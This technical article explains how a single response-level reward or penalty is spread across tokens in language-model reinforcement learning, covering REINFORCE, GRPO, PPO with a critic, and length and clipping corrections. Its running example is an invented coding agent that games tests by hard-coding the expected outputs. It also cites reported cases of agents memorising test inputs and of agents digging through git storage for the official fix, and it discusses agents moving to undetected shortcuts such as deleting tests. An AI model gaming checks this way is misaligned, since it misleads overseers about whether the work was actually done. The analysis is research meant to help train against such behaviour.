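# How one reward or penalty for a whole response is spread over its tokens in language model reinforcement learning

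## What happens when a whole response gets one score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its reasoning, programming and use of tools. The model usually receives one score for a whole response, which may be thousands of words long, and the score does not show which sentences went right or wrong. The training algorithm still has to turn that score into a change for every token, or small unit of text, in the response. How it does this matters a lot when the score is bad, because a bad outcome may start with a decision the model wrote down long before the step that did the damage.

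### How a model writes, and how a score changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from such steps, treats the chain of thought as a string of tokens like any other. The model generates a sentence of reasoning and a line of code in the same way, and "response" here covers both.

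*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, describes the basic loop. The current model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. For each token, the optimiser takes the direction of parameter change that would make the token more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative number makes it less likely. Each step changes the model only a little, but a run may go through thousands of batches or more.

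The reward is the number the scorer gives the response. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it may come from a model of human preferences, a unit test, a mathematical verifier or a fixed rule. When it comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A penalty is a negative reward, such as −1 for deleting a file that the user wanted to keep.

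Training usually subtracts a baseline, the score to expect on a problem, from the reward and uses the result, called the advantage, in the update. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward, 0.25, can serve as the baseline, so the advantage is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The advantage multiplies the update for each token, so training lowers the probability of the six wrong answers even though none of them received a negative reward.

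Some algorithms take the baseline from a critic, a second learned model that predicts the final score from a partial response. A critic might predict 0.6 halfway through a sound derivation and 0.1 just after an algebra mistake. Because the prediction changes as the response unfolds, each token can have its own advantage. Lambert explains that methods without a critic generally give every token in a response the same advantage. This is called uniform credit.

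Credit assignment means deciding how much each token or step contributed to the score. If a forty-line proof fails because line 12 dropped a minus sign, good credit assignment attributes the failure to line 12. A single reward at the end does not identify that line, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes credit assignment for long responses as an open research problem.

Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token at a given position. It is close to zero after "the capital of France is" but high after "the best way to begin is", since the response could continue in several ways.

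### A coding agent that special-cases its tests

A coding agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of coding models that look for a ready-made answer instead of working one out, describes this loop. The model writes something, the surrounding program runs any tool call it contains and adds the output to the history, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

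Suppose an agent is asked to write a function that converts dates between two calendars. The repository contains six tests, which the agent can read and run. Early in the run, it can either work out the conversion or special-case the tests by returning the six expected results for the six test inputs and nothing useful for any other date. It writes that the quickest route is to match the expected outputs. It then writes a few hundred tokens that don't affect this choice, including a description of the file layout and a reminder to keep the indentation consistent. Finally, it edits the file to return the six results. The tests pass, but a separate check finds the special-casing, and the trainer gives the run a penalty.

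The story is invented, but Gui lists special-casing test inputs among the known ways to earn a reward without doing the task, along with altering or deleting tests and exiting early with a success status. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

The separate check is necessary because the tests cannot supply this penalty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, observes that tests verify that a patch passes, not that the agent arrived at it legitimately. One possible check is a method that Zhao and colleagues use for measurement. They keep a second set of tests hidden from the agent, which combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time. Code that meets the specification passes both sets, but memorised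 answers pass only the visible one. All the models they tried could reach near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed sharply. A penalty based on the gap between the two scores would also punish honest mistakes, because some of the failures came from features that worked alone but not together, which can happen when an agent isn't trying to cheat.

The run contains action tokens and reasoning tokens. Action tokens are the ones the environment executes, which here are the edit command and the calls that run the tests. Reasoning tokens are the text the agent writes around its actions. A few of these are planning tokens, such as those in the phrase about matching the expected outputs, which set the direction for everything after. The rest are filler. Actions are usually easy to distinguish from reasoning, because the surrounding program has to identify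 the tool call to run it. *HE-SNR* (2026), a paper on preparing models for software tasks, accordingly writes a run as a repeating sequence of observation, reasoning and action. Which reasoning tokens count as planning is a matter of judgement, and researchers draw the line in different places.

Training often makes neither distinction. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), which proposes a method for agents, criticises existing ones for not separating reasoning tokens from action tokens when they assign credit.

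### What the scorer reads and what the update changes

Which text is scored and which tokens the update changes are separate choices in a training run, though people often confuse them. Suppose that in the calendar example both the tests and the separate check are applied only to the finished code. Training still affects the sentence about matching the expected outputs, even though that sentence wasn't scored, because the advantage applies to the whole response.

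In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model on real repositories, using a test suite that evaluated only the patch the agent submitted at the end. All the tokens the model generated during the attempt, including its reasoning, received the resulting advantage. The exceptions were messages with invalid tool calls or malformed reasoning, which received a fixed −5. Prompts and tool output had zero weight. When an attempt failed, the system copied the failed patch into the prompt for a second try, so the patch's tokens counted only in the attempt that generated them.

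So what decides whether a token gets an update is who wrote it. The same rule appears in *GEAR* (2026), another training method for agents, which keeps tool output in the context and masks it from the training signal. For the calendar run it works out like this:

| Text in the run | Does the scorer read it? | Does the update act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | No | No |
| The plan to match expected outputs | No | Yes |
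| Filler about layout and indentation | No | Yes |
| The edit command | Only through its effect on the code | Yes |
| Test log from the environment | No | No |

A trainer can also change what the scorer reads without changing the update rule. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared such scorers for models that answer factual questions. In one condition, an evaluator split the whole chain of thought into claims and checked each one. In another, it scored only the final answer. Checking all the reasoning was expensive and gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the evaluator mistook tentative or self-corrected steps for final claims that were false. Scoring only the answer did well on one benchmark but added little on two others. Both conditions used a training algorithm that, in its standard form, updates the reasoning tokens whether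 or not the scorer has read them. Scorers can also be given the reasoning by accident, as happened with graders in some of OpenAI's training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that case.

The penalty in the calendar example therefore applies to the plan, the filler and the edit. Does it make the plan rarer, or only the edit?

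As a made-up example, suppose the agent adopts the special-casing plan in 20% of runs and makes the edit in 90% of those, so it special-cases in 18% of all runs. Training then lowers that figure to 9%. The agent might now adopt the plan in only 10% of runs and still carry it out 90% of the time, or it might adopt the plan in 20% of runs as before but make the edit in only 45% of them. The share of special-cased submissions falls by the same amount in both cases. In the second case, though, the agent still sets out to special-case as often as before, and more than half the time it then does something else. It may do honest work instead, or it may find a shortcut that the check does not catch, such as deleting a failing test.

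The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so lowering any token's probability lowers the probability of the whole response. The penalty alone therefore does not determine which tokens become less likely.

A model can pursue one aim in many ways. Gui removed every later commit from the repositories, including the official fix, but nearly every model still looked for it. Some moved from the branch history to git's raw storage and then to the rest of the filesystem. Gui had blocked those routes at test time rather than penalising them in training, so the experiment gives a concrete example of the worry but doesn't show that a penalty produces the same shift.

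### How long the responses are

The problem grows with length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts an easy maths answer at about 500 tokens and a run on a real software problem at more than 100,000. The survey's typical ranges are these:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder maths problems (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
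| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Issues in real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Token totals for agents can include text that the model read but did not write. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, mainly because the same growing context goes back into the model repeatedly. Far fewer tokens receive an update. Late in training, Liufu and colleagues' agents generated about 16,000 tokens per attempt, over about 62 tool calls.

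Even at that length, a twenty-token plan accounts for only about one in every 800 tokens, and under uniform credit each of its tokens gets the same advantage as every other token in the response. Zhang regards uniform credit as a crude approximation that works tolerably for short answers but becomes less informative as runs get longer. For example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In the calendar run, those correct actions include opening the right file and running the tests, and the penalty makes them less likely too.

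## Turning one score into a weight for each token

Uniform credit goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that most current methods modify. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it from the expected score, written J. To get J, take every response y that the model could write, multiply its score R(y) by the probability p(y) that the model writes it, and add up the results:

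J = Σ p(y) × R(y)

Training follows the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest. Differentiating the sum gives Σ R(y) × ∇p(y). Nobody can add up every possible response, and the expression isn't an average over responses the model writes, so sampling can't estimate it directly. A standard identity fixes this. The gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y), so ∇p(y) equals p(y) × ∇log p(y), and therefore:

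∇J = the average, over sampled responses, of R(y) × ∇log p(y)

The trainer can now sample some responses, score them and take the average. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The gradient has one term per token, and R(y) multiplies every term. In an agent's run, the product of probabilities also includes those of the tool outputs, such as test logs. These probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so their gradients are zero and the tool outputs contribute nothing to the update.

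Reinforcement learning can give each step a different multiplier. A step cannot affect earlier rewards, so the usual refinement multiplies each step by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step on. In a game that awards points along the way, the return changes from step to step. A language model usually receives a reward only at its last token, so the return is R at every token.

Many reinforcement learning systems also discount rewards, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Lambert reports that virtually all training on human feedback sets this factor to 1 because the scorer judges the response as a whole, but adds that discounting may return for training agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions. With a factor of 0.99 per token, each token of a plan written 1,000 tokens before the end of a response would receive about 0.00004 of a penalty given at the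 end, while each of the last few tokens would receive nearly all of it.

The last ingredient is the baseline, b. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on which token the model picks. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's contributions cancel on average. The REINFORCE update is then:

update from token t = (R − b) × ∇log p(yₜ | the text before it)

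If the calendar agent's run scores −1 and the baseline is −0.2, every token in the plan, the filler and the edit gets a weight of −0.8.

### GRPO and its group baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt. For response i, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores)

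Every token in the response gets Aᵢ. In a group of four responses with scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify whether it uses the population or sample standard deviation, and the sample version would give +1.5 and −0.5. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +1 and −0.33.

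*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all four responses score −1, the mean is also −1 and every advantage is zero, so a penalty shared by the whole group produces no update. Groups in which every answer is right also produce no update. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers. Adding this step raised its model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50 points.

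This is a problem when the model already has the habit being penalised. If the calendar agent special-cases in 95% of its runs, and the check catches every case, 81% of groups of four contain only penalised runs. Those groups do nothing to discourage the habit. With groups of 16, the share falls to 44%. A critic helps only for a while. If it predicts 0 and the run scores −1, the advantage is −1, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as the critic's prediction approaches −1.

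### What a critic does to the weights

Tokens can receive different credit even when the response gets only a single score at the end. Mishra and colleagues first write the advantage at token t as the final score minus the score expected at that point in the response. They then replace that expected score with the one at the start of the response, which gives every token the same advantage. This is a choice of baseline, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, doesn't make this replacement.

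PPO trains a critic, whose prediction just before token t can be written Vₜ. After each token, it computes how much the outlook changed:

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then works backwards from the end:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ × Aₜ₊₁

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's weight is only the change it caused in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, its weight is the sum of that change and all later ones, which equals the final score minus Vₜ. According to Shen and colleagues, λ = 1 gives unbiased but noisy weights, while λ = 0 gives steadier weights that are biased by the critic's errors.

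Suppose a four-token response gets a final score of −1, and the critic predicts −0.2, −0.2, −0.9 and −0.9 before the four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
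| Single baseline of −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Token 2 can stand for the plan to match the expected outputs, and tokens 3 and 4 for the edit. The critic's prediction drops once the plan is written, so the plan gets most of the penalty. The edit gets little because a bad score was already likely by then.

That depends on the critic lowering its prediction right after the plan, though. If the prediction drops only after the first token of the edit, the four predictions are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.9. With λ = 0, the advantages become 0, 0, −0.7 and −0.1, so the plan gets no penalty. With λ = 1, they are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.1, so the plan is still penalized, but so is the harmless token before it.

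### Why many teams dropped the critic

The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as one reason for removing it. Another is that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. This becomes harder as responses get longer.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, makes the main case for bringing the critic back. It argues that critics fail on long reasoning for fixable reasons. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final score's share in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.006, so nearly all of that token's advantage comes from the critic's predictions. Those predictions start out wrong because trainers usually initialise the critic from a reward model, which learned to score finished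 answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. In the paper's tests, ordinary PPO reached only 5 points on AIME 2024, and the model stopped reasoning and just gave answers.

They first train the critic alone on responses from a fixed model. After that, the critic learns with λ = 1, while the policy uses a λ that depends on the response's length L:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × L)

Raising λ with the length of the response spreads the advantage over a window of roughly 5% of the response. λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The resulting system scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO and 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Its score fell to 11 without the critic's initial training and to 45 with a fixed λ.

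These results show that a badly trained critic ruins the run. They are weaker evidence that a good critic accounts for the ten-point lead over DAPO, because *VAPO* also adds a loss that imitates correct answers, which adds about 6 points, and reports no run that removes only the critic. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions on theoretical grounds how faithful the critic's predictions can be. Long responses also remain difficult. With λ at 0.998, a plan written 9,000 tokens before the end of a 10,000-token response gets almost nothing directly from the final score. A penalty reaches the plan only if the critic's prediction drops within the next several hundred tokens.

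### Averaging per response or over all tokens

PPO and GRPO put the advantage into a larger formula. For a group of G responses, where response i has Lᵢ tokens, GRPO maximises:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρ × Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL

PPO uses the same core formula, but with a separate advantage Aₜ for each token. The ratio ρ, the clipping and the KL term are discussed below. The factor 1/Lᵢ averages over the tokens of each response, so a token's weight depends on the response's length. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a 100-token response and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one.

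Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a length bias. Among right answers, short ones get the stronger push per token. Among wrong answers, long ones get the weaker penalty, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant such as the maximum length. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. Here are the rules side by side, for a group of four responses totalling 2,000 tokens with a maximum length of 2,000. The advantage stays at −0.58, and the common factor 1/G is left out:

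| Averaging rule | Per token, 100-token response | Per token, 1,000-token response | Totals for the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response (GRPO) | −0.0058 | −0.00058 | −0.58 and −0.58 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | −0.00116 | −0.00116 | −0.116 and −1.16 |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | −0.00029 | −0.00029 | −0.029 and −0.29 |

The last two rules weight all tokens equally, so longer responses have more total influence. Under the first rule, padding a special-casing run to twice its length halves the penalty on each token of the plan.

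Several experiments support the length-bias explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth in length, mostly by shortening wrong answers, while maintaining reasoning performance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained with a related method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong responses than when it learned from right ones alone, as the explanation predicts. The bias also predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

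The effect of the averaging method varies. In *DAPO*, switching to the average over all tokens added one point on AIME and made training more stable. Removing that average from *VAPO* lowered the score by 7 points. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) suggests that variation in response length is one reason for the difference. Averaging within each response made training unstable for a model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but worked well for another model whose answers varied less. Lambert warns that if the software splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients, the balance between short and long responses can flip.

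### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), goes further, saying such prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare response in each group. In a group of four with one right answer, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 3.46, compared with 4 for an even split. Without the division, the totals are 1.5 and 2. The division therefore narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups but doesn't reverse it.

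It is debatable whether the extra weight is bad. Lambert notes that prompts with only one or two successes may be the hardest ones, where the model can learn the most from a success. Rare failures also get extra weight. If one response in 16 gets a penalty of −1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is −3.87 with division by the standard deviation and −0.94 without it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also cancels the size of a penalty when the other responses all have the same score. With scores of 0, 0, 0 and −1, the penalised response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. A penalty of −100 gives exactly the same advantages. If the group also contains a right answer, a huge penalty nearly erases the difference between that answer and the unpenalised wrong ones. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, but changing the −1 to −100 gives +0.59,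 +0.57, +0.57 and −1.73.

Dropping the division doesn't fully restore the trainer's control. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW, the standard optimiser, largely cancels the effect of multiplying all the rewards by the same factor, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The proof assumes there is no KL term. If there is one, larger rewards count for more relative to that term.

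### Clipping and probability ratios

Generating responses is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model no longer matches the one that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio ρ, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. A token gets no further gradient once ρ rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. ε is usually 0.2. Every ratio is 1 at the first step on a batch, so clipping had no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, which took only one step per batch.

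With more steps, clipping makes the weights uneven even though the advantages are equal. *DAPO* explains that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it hits the limit, while a token at 0.9 would have to reach an impossible 1.08. Because new approaches begin with unlikely tokens, DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28. Another method, CISPO, caps the ratio but lets every token keep its gradient. Lambert explains that such changes address the concern that clipping can drop rare but important tokens, such as key reasoning steps. Fontana and colleagues prove that even after clipping has set the gradient to zero, AdamW's momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, keeps moving the model in the same direction.

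Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, object to token-level ratios altogether. The reward belongs to the whole response, they argue, so the correction should too. A ratio based on one sampled token mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. GSPO uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_L)^(1/L)

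Either all tokens in the response then get the same factor, or none get an update. Because averaging keeps s close to 1, the limits are narrow, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. Suppose one token in a well-scored 1,000-token response has doubled in probability, while the rest are unchanged. Then s is about 1.0007, and the whole response drops out of the update, whereas GRPO would clip only that token.

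In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. The tests used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. About 10% of the active experts changed after every update, which made token-level ratios fluctuate sharply. But *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that GSPO learned about equally well on the same kind of model with and without the ratio as a weight, so the benefit may come from clipping whole responses rather than from the weighting. GSPO also makes credit more uniform than GRPO does, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating an entire reasoning trace as a single unit. However, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that accepts a different advantage for each token.

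### Per-token KL penalties

The KL term penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It compares the two models' probabilities at each token, so it can give tokens different weights even when the score gives them all the same weight. PPO traditionally subtracts the term from the reward at each token. GRPO adds it to the overall formula, as shown above, and doesn't change the advantage. RLOO adds up the penalty over the response and subtracts the total from the score, so every token gets the same weight again.

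If the reference model already tended to special-case tests, the KL term works against the penalty by pulling the probabilities of the plan's tokens back towards their old values. Many teams that train reasoning models now leave this term out. *DAPO* omits it because such models need to move far from where they started. Liu and colleagues omit it because an automatic check, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable when the model moves that far.

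### When several responses share an opening

Plans come early in a response, and several responses in a group may begin with the same words. Those tokens have the same context in each response, so their updates differ only in size and sign and can be added together. Fontana and colleagues show that the net update to a shared opening is scaled by the sum of the responses' advantages, each multiplied by the weight the algorithm gives that response. If the whole group shares the opening and the weights are equal, the sum is zero.

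Suppose all four of the calendar agent's runs begin with the plan to match the expected outputs, and the check catches only one. That run scores −1 and the others score 0, which gives advantages of −1.73 for the caught run and +0.58 for each of the others. These sum to zero, so with equal weights the update has no net effect on the plan and acts only on the tokens after it.

Averaging within each response changes this for no good reason. If the penalised run has 2,000 tokens and the others have 1,000 each, the plan receives −1.73/2,000 from the first and 3 × 0.58/1,000 from the rest, for a total of about +0.0009. The plan becomes slightly more likely just because the penalised run was the longest. If that run had been 500 tokens long, the total would have been about −0.0017, and the plan would have become less likely.

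### What published models use

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made different choices about these settings. Fontana and colleagues put ten methods into a common notation. Four of them are tied to published models:

| Model | Method | Averages over | Divides by standard deviation? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | Each response | Yes | Per token |
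| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GRPO variant | Each response | No | Per token |
| Qwen3 (mid-2025 versions) | GSPO | Each response | Yes | Per response |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | All tokens | Yes | Per token, capped |

DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted only one of Dr. GRPO's two corrections. All four models come from 2025, and none of the methods uses a critic. GSPO has since spread to research on agents. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it at every stage of training, citing its stability on long runs.

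More recent changes mostly address a mismatch between the program that generates responses and the program that trains the model. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Lambert reports that the major open-source training frameworks now multiply each token's update by a correction for this, capped to prevent extreme values (at 2 in one framework). A newer correction, score centering, removes a bias that pulls the model towards the generating program's probabilities, and Lambert says that many leading labs have quietly reported using it. So tokens in one response often get different weights, but these differences come from how probabilities shifted between programs or between updates and don't show which token caused the bad outcome.

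## Working out what the shared weight does over many samples

*ProCAP* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, makes the common criticism that uniform credit penalises useful turns in failed runs, and adds that it rewards harmful turns in successful ones. Both are true of any single run, but training adds up many runs, and a useful turn appears in a larger share of successful runs than of failed ones. Suppose an agent takes a certain turn in half its runs, and succeeds in 50% of the runs with the turn and 30% of those without it. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average score is 0.4, so the turn gets a weight of +0.6 when the run succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. Half the runs with the turn succeed, so its average weight is +0.1, the difference between the average score of those runs and that of all runs.

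### What the average update contains

Take a fixed piece of text, h, that the model has written so far, and let p(v) be the probability that the next token is v. When the model picks v, the baseline b contributes b × ∇log p(v) to the update (with a minus sign, which doesn't matter here). Its average contribution is:

Σ p(v) × b × ∇log p(v) = b × Σ ∇p(v) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity behind REINFORCE, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The baseline can move outside the sum only if it is the same for every v. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the baseline can depend on the prompt and the text before the token, but not on the token itself.

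GRPO's group mean breaks this condition because it includes the score of the response being updated, but this only changes the size of the update, not its direction. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that using the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the update from using the mean of the other responses' scores, where G is the group size. With a group of four, every update is three quarters as large.

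The score itself works in a similar way. Let Q(v) be the average final score of responses that continue from h with token v, and let V be the average over all continuations, Σ p(v) × Q(v). Since V is the same for every v, subtracting it changes nothing on average:

average update at this position = Σ p(v) × (Q(v) − V) × ∇log p(v)

Q(v) − V is how much picking v changes the expected score, which is the advantage a perfect critic would assign to the token. So uniform credit and perfect token-by-token credit produce the same average update, and differ only in how much individual updates vary around it.

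The effect is easiest to see on the logits, the raw numbers that the network outputs for each possible token and then converts into probabilities. When the model picks token k, the gradient of the log-probability on k's logit is 1 − p(k). When it picks any other token, the gradient on k's logit is −p(k). Putting these into the formula gives:

average gradient on the logit of k = p(k) × (Q(k) − V)

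For tokens later in a response, this has to be multiplied by the probability that the model reaches that point at all.

### A plan, an act and some filler

Suppose the calendar agent begins with either plan A, to match the expected outputs, or plan B, to work out the conversion. Plan A leads to the special-casing edit 80% of the time, and plan B leads to it 10% of the time, when the agent gets stuck and gives up. Every response that contains the edit scores −1, and every other response scores 0.

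If the agent picks each plan half the time, its expected score before planning is −0.45. Choosing plan A lowers the expected score to −0.8, so the average gradient on plan A's logit is 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.45) = −0.175. Making the edit after plan A lowers the expected score from −0.8 to −1, so the average gradient on the edit's logit is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.08. On average, the penalty therefore pushes plan A's logit down about twice as hard as the edit's.

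Now suppose the agent picks plan A 99% of the time:

| | Plan A in 50% of runs | Plan A in 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score before the plan | −0.45 | −0.793 |
| Average gradient on plan A | −0.175 | −0.007 |
| Average gradient on the edit after plan A | −0.08 | −0.158 |
| Average gradient on filler | 0 | 0 |

The act now gets a push about 23 times as strong as the plan does, although the penalty and the algorithm haven't changed. Because the agent almost always picks plan A, writing that plan barely changes the expected score.

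Filler words get an average update of zero even after a bad plan. In the 50% case, suppose that after plan A the agent writes either "the tests are in this folder" (60% of the time) or "the tests live in this folder" (40%). The average advantage after plan A is −0.8 + 0.45 = −0.35, whichever word it uses. Writing "are" changes the logit of "are" by −0.35 × 0.4 = −0.14 on average. Writing "live" changes the logit of "are" by +0.35 × 0.6 = +0.21 on average, because making one word less likely makes the other more likely. The average change to the logit of "are" is therefore 0.6 × (−0.14) + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.

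The push on plan A has a simple general form. If the agent picks it with probability p, the average gradient is:

−p × (1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.1)

The push a penalty gives a plan is proportional to 1 − p, the probability of sampling the alternative, and to the last factor, which is how much better the alternative scores. If plan B also led to the edit 80% of the time, plan A would get no push. With the numbers above, the act gets the harder push once plan A's probability passes about 77%.

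When 99% of runs use plan A, nearly all of the small push against it comes from the one run in a hundred that uses plan B, since those runs usually avoid the penalty and get a large positive advantage. But 92% of groups of eight contain no such run. Every response in those groups opens with plan A, so with equal weights the plan gets no net update.

Repeating the average update shows where this leads. These are the results of 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01, from each starting point:

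| | 50% start: before | After | 99% start: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that adopt plan A | 50% | 11% | 99% | 98.9% |
| Plan A runs that end in the edit | 80% | 61% | 80% | 10% |
| All runs that end in the edit | 45% | 10% | 79% | 10% |

Both agents end up special-casing in about 10% of runs. The first has mostly given up the plan, while the second still adopts it almost every time but then usually does something other than the edit. By that point the two plans lead to the edit about equally often, so the penalty does almost nothing further to make plan A less likely.

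A perfect critic would give the same averages and the same outcome, because it changes only the noise. More runs with the other plan would help.

This calculation assumes that each choice has its own logits, which updates to other choices don't affect. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so an update aimed at the edit may also raise the probability of the plan, or lower it because the two concern similar things. We can't tell which from the calculation, so it gives a reason to expect trouble with entrenched plans but doesn't measure how bad it is.

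### How much noise there is to average out

The number of runs it takes for the average push to show also depends on how much the push varies between runs. When the agent picks plan A half the time, the push on the plan's logit from a single run has a mean of −0.175 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the noise is roughly as large as the signal after one run. When the agent picks plan A 99% of the time, the mean is −0.007 and the standard deviation is 0.075, and it takes about 115 runs on the same prompt for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the signal.

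Longer responses make the update noisier. The update from a response is its advantage multiplied by the sum of its tokens' gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* describes that sum as a random walk, whose variance grows with every token. A reward that arrives only at the end then scales the whole sum by one noisy number. In the paper's experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, methods with group-based baselines learned normally for a while, then collapsed as the gradients surged.

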